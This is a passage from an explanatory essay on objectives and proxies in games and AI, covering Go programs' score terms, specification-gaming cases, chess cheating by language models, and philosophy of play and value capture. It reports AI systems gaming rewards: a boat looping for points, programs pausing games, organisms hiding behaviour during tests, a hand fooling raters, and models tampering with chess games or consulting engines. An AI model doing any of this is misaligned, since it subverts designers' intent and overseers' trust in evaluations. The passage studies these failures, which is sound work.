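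| 1, 0 | 60.8% | 18.7 | 95.5% | 24.2 |
| 1, 0.5 | 52.5% | 22.4 | 90.7% | 36.2 |

Doubling its winning margin against an equal opponent lowered SAI's win rate by five percentage points, but against a weaker opponent SAI could more than double the margin with no measurable drop in its win rate.

The researchers also asked two strong amateurs to look for suboptimal moves by the winner in 40 games, without telling them which program had played. SAI, set to aim for high scores, had won 20 of the games, and Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on a later version of AlphaGo, had won the other 20 against the same weak opponent. SAI won by 16.0 points on average and Leela Zero by 6.3. The reviewers found no suboptimal moves in 18 of SAI's wins and 11 of Leela Zero's. But Leela Zero was the stronger program, winning 359 of 400 games against this version of SAI. The two programs had different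 networks, so their objectives may not explain the whole gap in strength.

When SAI played a Japanese professional and a top Korean amateur, the researchers turned the penalties off because they mainly wanted to win. SAI beat the professional 3–0 and the amateur 4–1, and the researchers noticed that it made some suboptimal moves.

### KataGo

KataGo, which David Wu developed at the trading firm Jane Street, includes the score in what the program maximises. If *x* is the final margin, winning contributes +1 and losing −1, and Wu adds a second term:

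*u*(*x*) = *c* · (2/π) · arctan((*x* − *x*₀)/*B*)

*B* is the width of the board and *x*₀ is KataGo's expected score at the start of its search. The weight *c* was 0.5 at first and 0.4 after two days of the main training run. The curve is steepest around the expected score, so small, likely gains count even when the game is decided. It flattens far from that score, so an unlikely chance of a huge win adds little. Since the second term always lies between −*c* and *c*, any win is worth more than any loss.

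In the 10-point lead example, wasting two points on a full-sized board now loses about 0.033 units when *c* is 0.5. This is equivalent to a drop of 1.7 percentage points in winning chance, compared with 0.03 percentage points from the win term alone. The drawback is that KataGo will choose a slightly riskier move if the move gains enough points.

This did not stop KataGo from becoming very strong. In shorter training runs, Wu found that removing only the score term made KataGo learn more slowly. One likely reason is that the score still helps distinguish good moves from bad once a game is decided. After 19 days of training, KataGo was as strong as ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of a later DeepMind program, with about a fiftieth of the computation, according to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*. KataGo had many other improvements, so the score term explains only part of this result.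 The term also does not guarantee a perfect endgame. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2024) compared the program with a solver that can calculate the best move in certain endgames, and KataGo did not always match it.

### Margin as a proxy for winning

AlphaGo's slack moves are probably not a case of Goodhart's law, because the rules of Go and AlphaGo's training both reward winning. People who object to a wasted point are judging the program by its margin, which is arguably the real proxy. Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) observe in *Leela Zero Score* that human players estimate the score during a game, not the probability of winning. The score is a sensible guide because a larger lead is usually safer, but a player who always tried to extend their lead would take unnecessary risks.

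If the margin of victory is a proxy for winning, optimising it hard should produce worse play. Morandin and colleagues explain how this could happen when a search averages scores. Suppose one move is certain to win by half a point, and another has a 10% chance of winning by 50 points and a 90% chance of losing by 4. The second move has the higher average margin, 1.4 points, but loses nine games out of ten.

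Pasqualini and colleagues tested this by training a 9 by 9 version of Leela Zero on the final margin instead of the result. They replaced the current network only when a new one won at least 55% of 400 games against it, so winning still had some influence on the training. The program stopped improving after 1.4 million games of self-play. It lost 14 of 15 games to one of the researchers, a strong amateur, although it had been clearly ahead several times. In balanced positions it repeatedly tried to increase the margin instead of accepting a narrow win, and attacked so recklessly that it lost. It also seemed to avoid sacrificing a few stones for a better result later. It won only 15.5% of its games against a mid-strength version of SAI.

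This result fits the idea that margin is a proxy that fails when a program optimises it hard, but it comes from one training run on a small board. The program may have been weak partly because scores are a noisier training signal than results, and some of its mistakes may have been those of any weak player. Together with KataGo's success, the experiment suggests that giving the score limited weight alongside winning is useful, but that replacing winning with the score is risky.

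### What people also want from a game

For a tournament, AlphaGo's objective is the right one, and the only proxy left is its estimate of the chance of winning. But people also use Go programs as teachers and practice partners, and for those purposes they need more than a program that wins. A learner studying the endgame wants to see the best moves, and a program that is certain to win may not play them. Changes in winning probability are also hard to interpret. In *Score mean versus probability*, a Go forum post, Gomoto prefers KataGo's estimate in points because a two-point mistake changes the probability by very different amounts in the opening and the endgame.

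Handicap games are another example. The stronger player gives the weaker one extra stones at the start so that both have a chance, and therefore begins far behind. From there, a program that considers only wins may be unable to tell its moves apart. Jane Street reports that such programs play extremely poorly when they are well behind, and that KataGo became popular partly because it handles handicaps well. The problem depends on the opponent, however. AlphaGo gave three other Go programs four stones each and still won 77%, 86% and 99% of the games. Two of SAI's networks won less than 5% of their games when they gave a weaker network a two-stone handicap, partly offset by komi. With *λ* set to 0.5, they won 12.0% and 22.5%, but a third network did not improve.

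The rules of Go define the score, so Wu and the SAI researchers could add it to their programs' objectives. A good teacher also chooses moves that the pupil can understand and learn from, but neither program's formula has a term for that.

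## A boat that scored points without finishing the race

The rules of Go determine who wins, so designers can train a program directly on winning. Many video games also keep a running score, which can measure something other than winning even though it looks like an equally good objective. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of the AI company OpenAI, describes a program that researchers trained on the score of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game.

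Most people who play CoastRunners try to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not directly by making progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark of how well learning systems play racing games.

The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to reach them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored more than it could have by completing the course normally, and on average 20% more than human players, so judged by score alone it was better at racing than people.

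### When looping beats finishing

The game could have offered a bonus for finishing, and a small calculation with invented numbers shows how large that bonus would have to be. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, multiplying them by a factor *γ* between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. Let one step be one lap of the lagoon, and let each lap earn *r* points. From the lagoon, the boat needs the time of *n* laps to reach the finish, where it receives a bonus *B*. Any targets on the rest of the course can count as part of *B*. The two plans are then worth:

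looping for ever = *r* + *γr* + *γ*²*r* + … = *r*/(1 − *γ*)

finishing = *γ*ⁿ*B*

Looping is better whenever *B* is less than *r*/((1 − *γ*)*γ*ⁿ). Suppose each of the three targets is worth one point, so *r* = 3, and the finish is five laps away.

| Discount factor (*γ*) | Value of looping for ever | Bonus needed to make finishing better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 192 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 46 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 51 |
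| 0.99 | 300 | 315 |

The necessary bonus is large at both ends of the table. When *γ* is close to 1, the bonus has to outweigh an endless series of future laps that count almost in full. When *γ* is low, a bonus five laps away is heavily discounted.

Under these rules, there is no advantage in looping for a while and then finishing, because the boat faces the same choice after every lap. That changes if the game has a time limit. Suppose the game stops after the time it takes to complete 20 laps, and there is no discount. If the bonus is worth more than the 15 points from five more laps, the best plan is to circle for 15 laps and then head for the finish, completing the race as late as possible.

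*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) attributes the boat's behaviour to reward shaping, which gives an agent some reward on the way to a goal so that it can start learning before it first succeeds. Shaping can change which behaviour is best unless it is "potential-based", meaning that the reward for each move depends only on the change in some measure of progress. If that measure were distance along the course, a boat that circled back to where it started would gain nothing from the loop. But the game already came with a score, whereas somebody would have to define progress for each new game.

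### Falling creatures, a paused game and an upturned block

Other systems have raised their scores in different ways without serving their intended purpose. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' first-hand accounts of programs that use simulated evolution. These programs generate many candidates, score them with a "fitness function", and make varied copies of the best to form the next generation.

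In work published in 1994, Karl Sims used this method to design creatures made of connected blocks in a simulated world with gravity and friction. He wanted them to find ways to move over land, perhaps with limbs or by wriggling like snakes. He measured their average speed over the ground during a life of ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid, and fell over. Some added a somersault, which carried them further. Their speed came from their initial height, but the measure did not distinguish it from speed produced by their own movements.

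*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that plays Nintendo games using an objective derived only from a short recording of Tom Murphy playing. Murphy presented the work at a humorous conference, but the program is real. It looks for places in the console's memory where the numbers tended to rise during the recording, since these often hold the score, the level or the player's position. It then tries many sequences of button presses and favours those that make these numbers rise.

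This worked well for the first levels of Super Mario Bros. and badly for Tetris, in which players fit falling pieces together to complete lines. The program stacked pieces carelessly and never completed a line, perhaps because placing a piece immediately earns a few points. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it paused the game and left it paused. Murphy wanted the program to make progress in the game, but he measured numbers in memory, some of which can rise without any progress. He suspected that pausing Bubble Bobble looked like modest progress because values such as the position in the music kept advancing.

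Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, maintains a public list of such cases. Her post *Specification gaming examples in AI* limits the list to clear hacks and excludes solutions that are merely poor. It had about 60 entries by 2020. The list shows how many kinds of mistake are possible, but not how often training goes wrong, because it contains only failures.

In one entry, a robot arm was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The reward was the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. Picking up the block and placing it is fairly difficult, so the agent flipped it upside down, which also raised the bottom face. The researchers cared about the position of the whole block but had measured the height of only one face. Krakovna and colleagues note that a fuller description would also require the top face to be above the bottom one,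 and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

### Language models told to win at chess

The boat, the creatures and the robot arm learned their behaviour from the score they exploited. Language models can also find loopholes in a task they receive only as a written instruction. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI agents, tested this with chess, and TIME reported the results in February 2025.

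The researchers told seven models to win against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs and far better than any of them. Each model could write out its reasoning before it moved. The researchers ran hundreds of trials per model between 10 January and 13 February. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to win by interfering with the game in 37% of trials, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 11%. Only o1-preview succeeded, in 6% of trials. In one of them it wrote that the task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly".

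Two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried this only after the researchers gave them hints. OpenAI's newer o1 and o3-mini did not do it at all. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told TIME that the numbers were approximate, because companies change their models without announcing it. The study leaves out early tests in which o1-preview broke the rules more often, because the rate later fell. R1 also had less time to reason than o1-preview, because demand for it was heavy during the study.

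Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, gives the figures from the researchers' revised version of the paper, dated August 2025. The model o1-preview went outside the rules in 36% of 123 runs, close to the earlier result, but OpenAI's o3 did so in 88% of its runs and never won by normal play.

AlphaGo could not have done anything similar, because it could only choose legal moves. The language models in the chess study worked on a computer where they could also do other things. Winning was a reasonable objective in both cases, but the language models could win without playing the game.

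Critics argued that the prompt invited this behaviour. The models were told to win, not to play chess, against an opponent they could not beat, and were encouraged to look around before they started. The prompt did not describe a tournament or a test of chess skill. A programmer testing chess software might have good reasons to alter a game, so a model could have interpreted the task as a puzzle with an unconventional solution. Palisade's staff replied that nearly all chess games follow well-known rules, and that most of the models had received the same instructions without behaving this way. That reply is reasonable but not decisive, because the other models may have been less able to find a way to alter the game, or may have interpreted an ambiguous request differently.

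Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, tested the effect of the wording. They repeated a 2026 variant of the experiment by Dean Valentine, in which a model could get help from a second chess program during the game. In the original prompt, the aim was to measure the model's ability to beat the best chess algorithms. They changed only that sentence, so that the aim was to measure its chess ability "with other players". In twenty games with each prompt, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sought help in 90% of games with the original wording and 15% with the new wording. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the figure fell from 30% to zero.

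So the critics were largely right about prompts of this kind. If honest play cannot achieve what a prompt asks for, a high rate of rule-breaking is poor evidence that a model would cheat in an ordinary game. But three of GPT-6 Astra's twenty games with the new wording still involved outside help.

Phan and colleagues also designed board-game tests that avoid the problem. The model starts a game of chess or Go from a favourable position against another model, so an honest win looks possible, and the task makes clear that the model should do its own work. A chess or Go engine is within reach, and using it counts as cheating. The rates ranged from zero to 100%:

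| Model | Games with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% |
| Kimi K3 | 34% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% |
| Grok 4.7 | 100% |

When the researchers added "Don't cheat!" to the chess prompt, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 never cheated, but Gemini 3.8 Flash still cheated in 87% of games, which an ambiguous prompt cannot explain. Low cheating rates are harder to interpret, because a model that ignores one planted opportunity to cheat may take another. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, never cheated at board games but did in every one of the benchmark's creative-writing tasks.

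### Whether a better score is enough

Krakovna and colleagues attribute these cases to the description of the task, not to the learning algorithm. This makes them look like design bugs that a better score would fix. They add that finding a loophole is even a good sign when researchers only want to know whether an algorithm can maximise a given score.

Some repairs were also simple. Sims let each creature settle before measuring its speed, so it could no longer score well by falling over. In another experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, simulated animals had to learn which foods were poisonous. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, and the animals evolved to eat every other item without learning anything about either. Putting the items in random order solved this.

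Other repairs took several attempts. Peter Krcah wanted simulated creatures to jump, and first scored each one by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Some creatures scored well by being tall towers that never moved. He then scored each creature by how far its lowest block rose from the ground. Some scores improved nearly tenfold, which looked like a great success until Krcah watched the creatures move. The high scorers were long poles with a heavy top that tipped over head first and swung their feet into the air.

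Charles Ofria, who studied how digital organisms cope with frequent mutations, needed three attempts to stop them from evolving to reproduce faster. He first tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed any that reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop reproducing during the test. He then made those inputs resemble the normal ones, but organisms evolved that only sometimes did the tasks that sped up their reproduction, so many passed the test. He finally succeeded by tracking reproduction rates along each line of descent while the experiment ran.

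William Punch and a group of physicists used a program to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, relying on the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between them. The program put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected the model, but the next result broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

A repair may also remove something useful. Murphy could have stopped his Tetris program from pausing by taking away the pause button, but he was reluctant. In Bubble Bobble, the same program paused for about a thousand frames when its prospects were poor, until the search found a good sequence of moves by chance. The program then resumed and killed three monsters in quick succession. Murphy suggested letting the search skip a turn instead, which might keep this benefit without the pause button.

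All these repairs depended on somebody noticing the problem. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes small test worlds with two scores: the reward the agent receives and a hidden measure of what the designers want. This works well for comparing learning methods, but the task must be simple enough for the designers to write down what they want. For most tasks, a person who understands the purpose has to look at the behaviour.

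OpenAI's post on CoastRunners proposes methods that rely less on a hand-written score, but it reports no trial of them on the game. A system could imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to finish the race. That would probably have kept the boat on the course, but the result depends on what the system learns from the demonstration. Murphy's program derived its objective from his own play and still ended up pausing the game. People could also rate the agent's behaviour, and OpenAI thought a very small amount of this feedback might have been enough. But Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that the person rating it believed it had grasped the object.

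OpenAI's third suggestion was to train a system on many similar games, so that it might infer that the point of a race is to finish. But OpenAI warned that a system trained on racing games with only a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving the road as unimportant where the stakes were higher.

Krakovna and colleagues also argue that exploits of simulator bugs are relevant outside simulations, because the underlying problem is that the designer assumed something false about the world. The designer of a traffic-management system, for example, might assume without thinking about it that the routing software has no security flaws. They add that a better learning algorithm can find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss, so a repaired score may become exploitable again as algorithms improve.

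Even a correct score does not guarantee the right behaviour. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) describe systems that remain capable in new situations but pursue a goal their designers did not intend. They call this goal misgeneralisation.

Changing the scoring was not the obvious fix for the chess study either, because a legal win was already the right criterion. The experimenters could limit what the models were able to do, or the developers could train models to keep to the rules unprompted. Developers have had mixed success with such training. After o1 and o3-mini did not tamper with the game, TIME noted that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the company had patched this behaviour or made its models more honest in general. The 88% rate for o3 suggests that any improvement was not general enough to carry over to the next model.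 More recently, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

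## A person who plays to win and for other reasons

In its chess study, Palisade instructed language models to win, and some of them went outside the game to try to do so. People also try hard to win games, but winning is seldom all they want from playing.

Suppose Maya invites three friends to try a new board game. *Games and the Art of Agency* (Nguyen, 2019) describes such an evening. The players sort cardboard tokens into piles before they know what the tokens are for. Then they read that gold tokens buy things during the game and that the player with the most green tokens wins. Nobody cared about green tokens ten minutes earlier, but now the players sweat when they fall behind and plot to steal each other's piles. After the game they scoop the tokens into a bag and lose interest in them.

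Maya tries hard to win. She also wants a close match, good company and friends who will want to play again, and this changes her choices. She invited people who play about as well as she does, so she can expect to win roughly one game in four. Somebody who cared only about winning would have invited beginners. In the first game she discovers that hoarding gold and blocking everyone else is tedious but nearly always works. She tries something else in the second game, whereas a pure maximiser of wins would use the same strategy all night.

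Then one of her friends, who rarely plays such games, makes a bad mistake in his opening moves. Nguyen discusses this situation in *The opacity of play* (2021). Exploiting the mistake would give an experienced player only a small advantage, but it would leave the newcomer with no chance for the rest of the game. Nguyen nearly always ignores such mistakes on a social evening, but he thinks players are usually right to punish them in a chess tournament, where the loser can resign and move on to the next game.

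A program that maximised Maya's wins over a whole year might also spare the newcomer, if it predicted that a miserable friend would stop playing and leave her with fewer games to win. But unlike Maya, it would stop sparing him as soon as it found opponents who didn't mind losing.

### Suits's definition of a game

Nguyen's explanation of this kind of play builds on the work of the philosopher Bernard Suits, whose book *The Grasshopper* appeared in 1978. Suits's short definition of playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

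His full definition starts with the prelusory goal, which is the state that players try to bring about, described without saying how ("lusory" comes from the Latin for play). In basketball it is the ball going through the hoop, and in Maya's game it is having the most green tokens. The constitutive rules forbid efficient ways of reaching that state, such as using a ladder or taking tokens from the box. Players who reach the prelusory goal by the permitted means achieve the lusory goal, which is roughly what people call winning. Players also have a lusory attitude, which means they accept both the goal and the inconvenient rules for the sake of the activity these make possible. Marathon runners, for example, don't take a taxi to the finish line, since being there is of no use to them unless they ran.

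On this definition, a chess model that tampers with the game has not won, because it has stopped playing chess. At best, it has reached the prelusory goal, a winning position on the board. A reward for winning gives a system no reason to follow a rule that makes winning harder. AlphaGo needed no lusory attitude because it could choose only legal moves.

Suits's definition fits Go, chess and most sports. He thought it covered all games, but Nguyen agrees with critics that it doesn't, since some make-believe and storytelling games have no obstacles to overcome.

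### Winning for the sake of the struggle

Suits's definition leaves open why someone wants to play. In *Games* (2020), Nguyen distinguishes the goal of a game, which players aim at while they play, from their purpose in playing it. In achievement play, people want the win itself or something it brings, such as prize money. In striving play, they adopt the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. One person can do both, like a poker player who enjoys the contest and also wants the money. Striving players need not value the struggle for itself, since some people run marathons for their health.

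For a striving player, winning can defeat the purpose of playing. Nguyen imagines starting a game of charades at a party for fun. If he plays so aggressively that he makes everybody else miserable, he may achieve the goal of the game but will have failed entirely in his purpose. The score in CoastRunners diverged from racing in a similar way, but a party host can notice the difference and do something about it.

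Achievement and striving players can be hard to tell apart during a game, because both try to win. Nguyen distinguishes them by what they do between games. He and his wife took up racquetball for exercise and enjoyment, and he tries as hard as he can to win each match. An achievement player would accept free lessons from a professional, but Nguyen would refuse them because he would pull ahead of his wife and spoil their matches.

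He also points to what he calls stupid games, which are fun only if people try to win but funniest when they fail. In Bag On Your Head, players with paper bags over their heads stumble around trying to pull off each other's bags. The best part is watching the winner, who is still searching for opponents after everyone else is out. Someone who valued only victory would not understand why people play it.

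Many people strive because they enjoy what the activity is like. Climbers praise the movement a route demands, chess players call some moves elegant, and Lee Sedol has described Go as an art. Friends can also cooperate by trying to beat each other. Nguyen (2016), in *Competition as Cooperation*, describes games as ways to turn competition into cooperation, which work only if the players really compete.

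Nguyen calls a goal such as collecting green tokens a disposable end, because people take it up for a while and then drop it. After a game, achievement players lose interest in the tokens but still care about winning the next game. For striving players, winning is also a disposable end, which they drop when the game is over.

### An inner player and an outer one

Nguyen argues that Maya would spoil the game if she kept her wider purpose in mind and chose every move to serve it. A friend of his was losing badly at Monopoly to his ten-year-old son, who enjoyed it so much that he kept slipping his father money to keep the game going. This makes sense if the purpose is the struggle, and so does refusing a checkmate to prolong a game of chess. But a player who has to worry about winning too soon cannot become absorbed in trying to win.

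He proposes that players have a layered agency. Maya sets up a temporary inner agent for whom winning is something like a final end, and this agent chooses the moves. Her enduring self monitors the game in the background. Now and then she checks whether everyone is having fun, and she would stop playing at once if a fire alarm went off or a friend in distress texted her. Layering also helps with purposes that people cannot easily achieve by aiming at them. Someone who keeps thinking about the need to relax will not relax, but may do so while trying to win a game.

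A simpler explanation is that players acquire no new goals and just pay more attention to some of their old ones. In reply, Nguyen returns to the example of charades. If the game makes the guests anxious, the host stops it, and winning then seems pointless to the host rather than just less important than the guests' comfort. This suggests that the goal existed only for the game, but the argument depends on how quitting feels, and more competitive people may feel differently.

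### Pretending to want victory

A rival view holds that striving players only pretend to want to win. Nguyen replies that pretenders behave differently. A con man who pretends to love a millionaire tries to look loving, and may harm the millionaire to keep up the act. Children who pretend that tree stumps are bears run towards more stumps, because they want a frightening game and don't want to escape. Maya, by contrast, does whatever she thinks will win within the limits she has set, and she can make real mistakes in trying.

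The philosopher Elisabeth Camp, in *Agency, Stability, and Permeability in "Games"* (2023), shows how defenders of the pretence view can answer this. They can accept that winning guides Maya's moves and stirs her emotions, but hold that a wish is real only if it connects with the rest of a person's beliefs and actions. On this view, a cinema-goer whose heart races at a monster is not really afraid, because he doesn't run away. Similarly, Maya does not really want to win, because away from the table she does little to help herself win, such as practising or looking for weaker opponents. The pretence view also needs only one agent, where Nguyen's needs two. Camp thinks the two sides have reached an impasse, since they agree on how players act and feel and disagree only on how to describe it.

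This dispute has little bearing on whether people have layered aims, meaning that they pursue an immediate goal within wider goals that can limit or replace it. Whether Maya wants to win or only pretends to, her wider goals determine when she starts, stops and holds back.

### Motives that leak

Camp thinks that winning is a real goal for striving players, but she objects to an assumption that Nguyen shares with the pretence view, that players seal off their motives during a game from their motives in the rest of life. She thinks this is fairly rare. In her experience, even skilled and engaged players often keep noticing how the others feel, and this affects which moves attract them.

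Motives also carry over from the game into life. Camp dislikes Monopoly partly because being able to enjoy ruining other people reveals something about her real character. After the game, a player may be quicker to notice chances to exploit people's financial weaknesses. Camp suspects that some players who become completely absorbed have slipped into achievement play.

Other philosophers had already given Nguyen similar examples. William Morgan gives his racquetball opponents the benefit of the doubt on close serves and avoids exploiting their weaknesses too much. Adrian Currie imagines a rich friend who offers a collection of Fabergé eggs to the winner of Bag On Your Head. The players would become serious and the game would stop being fun, so their original purpose must have been affecting how they played.

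Nguyen replied in 2021 that he had meant to show that complete absorption is possible, not that it is common. He also introduced the idea of a flickering agent. If Maya is one, she thinks only about winning for most of the game. At intervals, or when she notices that a friend is unhappy, she steps back, decides not to exploit a certain weakness, and goes back to playing as hard as she can within that limit. Nguyen thinks he plays this way with his regular group, but when he teaches beginners he usually keeps his wider purpose in mind throughout. In *Games Unlike Life* (2023), he replies to Camp that games are distinctive in how they regulate which reasons cross between the game and the rest of life.

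Camp's objection undermines the picture of one agent who plays and another who watches, but it does not count against layered aims. If Maya's wider goals affect all her moves, they limit her pursuit of winning more often than that picture suggests. But those limits are also less dependable, because her wish to win can displace the goals it was supposed to serve.

### When a measure takes over

Something similar can happen outside games. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) sets out three conditions for it: a person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still developing; their surroundings, often an institution, present a simplified version of those values, typically a number; and that version, unmodified, comes to dominate their practical reasoning in the area it covers.

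Nguyen's first example is a long European holiday that one of his relatives took with two old friends, John and Shelley. Both wore Fitbits, devices that count steps. They would not go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily target. Nguyen guesses they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. The step count was clearer than their other reasons, and they had no comparable number for art or friendship.

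Other people can use the same device without this happening. Nguyen imagines wanting to feel better in his body and less clumsy after too much time at a laptop. That is hard to aim at day to day, so he aims for a number of steps instead. After a few months he asks whether he is happier and his body works better. Depending on the answer, he carries on, adds other targets or gives up the device. He uses the step count as a proxy, and his wider values still determine whether he keeps it, whereas John and Shelley seem to have stopped asking whether they are better off.

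People may not notice the change, because they can still describe their values as they always did. Nguyen gives the example of an academic who still claims to care about truth and wisdom but judges each paper by its citations and writes more papers like the ones that were cited most.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen came to assume that success meant climbing the rankings of philosophy journals, according to *The Score*, a 99% Invisible episode about his 2026 book of the same name. Nobody told him to care about the rankings, but everyone talked about them. He grew so bored with what he was writing that he nearly left the profession. Instead he stopped chasing the rankings and followed his curiosity.

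These stories show what value capture looks like, but not how common it is. Better evidence comes from a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, which Nguyen summarises. After *US News & World Report* began to rank the schools, its rankings came to dominate most applicants' choices. Most schools gave up distinctive missions, such as serving disadvantaged communities, because the ranking formula did not count them. Administrators had to respond to the rankings even if their own values stayed the same, since a lower rank meant fewer applicants and donations. But Nguyen thinks most students came to care about the ranking itself. That is harder to establish, because employers also look at rankings, and a student who wanted only a good job might have chosen the same school.

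People often welcome value capture, because a clear number motivates them and is easy to explain to others. Nguyen accepts that the benefits can outweigh the harm. But institutions need measures they can apply in the same way everywhere, and he worries that these will not fit each person's circumstances. When he took up rock climbing, he adopted the usual aim of managing harder and harder routes, and it made him miserable. He then looked for elegant routes, tried to climb them with as much control as he could, and began to flourish.

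A crude score usually does less harm in a game, because players can abandon it. As 99% Invisible notes, nothing happens to people who quit a game, but people who ignore their targets at work may lose their jobs. The Tanner Humanities Center's *Thi Nguyen on gamification, scoring systems, and value capture* (2026), a report on a talk by Nguyen, describes value capture as losing the ability to opt out and assess whether something truly matters. But freedom to leave is not enough to prevent value capture, since John and Shelley could have taken off their Fitbits at any time.

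### What a fixed objective gives no reason to do

People can also pursue one measure at the expense of its purpose, so they differ from machines only in degree. The main difference is that people usually keep some ability to step back and judge the goal itself. Maya can stop playing, reinterpret the goal, change the rules or forgo a win. A system that maximises a fixed objective may be able to do similar things, but it has a reason to do so only when that increases the objective's value.

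| Action | Why a person might do it | When a maximiser would do something similar |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Nobody is enjoying the game | Stopping protects the score, as when Murphy's program paused Tetris |
| Reinterpret the goal | Pursuing it as usually understood has made them miserable | An unintended way of meeting the objective scores higher, as when the robot arm flipped the block |
| Change the rules | The game would be better | Winning would become easier, as when o1-preview interfered with its chess game |
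| Forgo a win | A newcomer would have no chance | Losing now leads to more wins later |

In Sign, a silent role-playing game, players invent a sign language and use it to try to tell each other a personal truth. Nguyen added a house rule that nobody reveals these truths afterwards, so the players never find out whether they understood each other. An agent that only maximised successful communication would gain nothing from this rule and lose useful feedback, but Nguyen and the people he plays with agree that it improves the game.

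The philosopher Elijah Millgram objects that games are a poor guide to life because they fix the player's goal, whereas in life people have to work out what their goals should be. Nguyen replies that players do this between games. They pursue a fixed goal for an hour, then ask whether the experience was worth having and choose what to play next.

Players can also compare the goals themselves. In many games by the board-game designer Reiner Knizia, players score only for the kind of goods they have least of. With three kinds of goods, a player who has 9, 8 and 2 scores 2, and a player who has 5 of each scores 5, although the first player has more goods in total. Nguyen finds that in Knizia's *Tigris & Euphrates* this makes players protect their own weak points and attack each other's, instead of just piling up points. A program could learn to play well under this rule or one that counted total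 goods. But if its objective were to win, the only reason it could have to prefer one rule would be that it made winning easier.

Maya's behaviour this evening is also consistent with maximising a very broad utility function that covers wins, friends and everything else she values. But nobody has written such a function down, and Maya is still finding out what belongs in it. Designers can give a system several aims, including close matches and good company, which would give it a reason to forgo a win. But if the combined objective is still fixed, the system has no reason to reconsider an aim that its designers included by mistake.

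The contrast applies only to systems that maximise a fixed objective, and trained models do not necessarily do this. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated at the board games in *CheatBench*, but this does not show whether it pursues winning as part of wider goals or has just learned to avoid this kind of cheating.

People do not always use their ability to step back. 99% Invisible reports that Nguyen, after five years of work on value capture, still catches himself thinking that he should reduce his nine-year-old's screen time. Screen time counts silly videos the same as ones about the causes of the world wars. One week his own screen time rose sharply because he was reading two translations of Kant on his iPad.

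## Professional Go after the programs

Maya can give up a win so that her friends enjoy the evening, but professional Go players have less freedom to do that because they compete for rankings and prize money. Once programs stronger than any person became available to them, the professionals had good reason to learn from them, and they soon changed how they trained and which openings they played.

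DeepMind never released AlphaGo to players. Leela, the first program of this kind that they could use, came out in February 2017, and most South Korean professionals now train with KataGo. *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* (Michelle Kim, MIT Technology Review, 2026) describes how Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, works with it. Every morning he opens the program, which marks the move it rates highest with a blue spot. He rearranges the stones on the screen and tries to understand why the program chose that move. Before a match he does this for most of his waking hours.

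The screen also shows the winning probability of each alternative move, but not the reasons for it. Kim Chae-young, one of the top female players, learned Go from her father, a professional player, and had to abandon much of what she knew. She told Michelle Kim that learning from the program is more about developing an intuition than reasoning through each move. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, says that top players can imitate the programs' moves but have not yet worked out the general principles behind them.

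A player can also use the program to test ideas. The American Go teacher Nate Morse describes his method in an interview by Lantz in *Go lives*. He might predict that a move will gain half a point, find that KataGo rates it three points worse, and try to work out why. He thinks people who look at the answer first learn less, because they no longer have a question to ask. He has also noticed that weaker players are now far too confident that a particular move is right.

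A 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League found that Shin Jin-seo's moves matched a program's choice 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5% for all players. A strong player and a strong program will often find the same good move independently, so agreement is not always imitation. Players also copied authorities before they had programs. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) gives the example of an eighth move that was becoming popular and had a respectable record. Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticised it in 1996, and it soon vanished from professional play.

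### Fewer patterns in the corners

Go players have long studied *joseki*, standard corner sequences that give both sides a fair result. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) measured how professionals' use of joseki changed. Their data cover 69,996 professional games from 2003 to 2021, with about 15 million moves by 1,714 players. They defined a pattern as the first eight moves in a corner, with the two players alternating. They used only the first corner in which the players fought, because the stones there affect play in the other corners. They compared games up to February 2017, when Leela came out, with later games.

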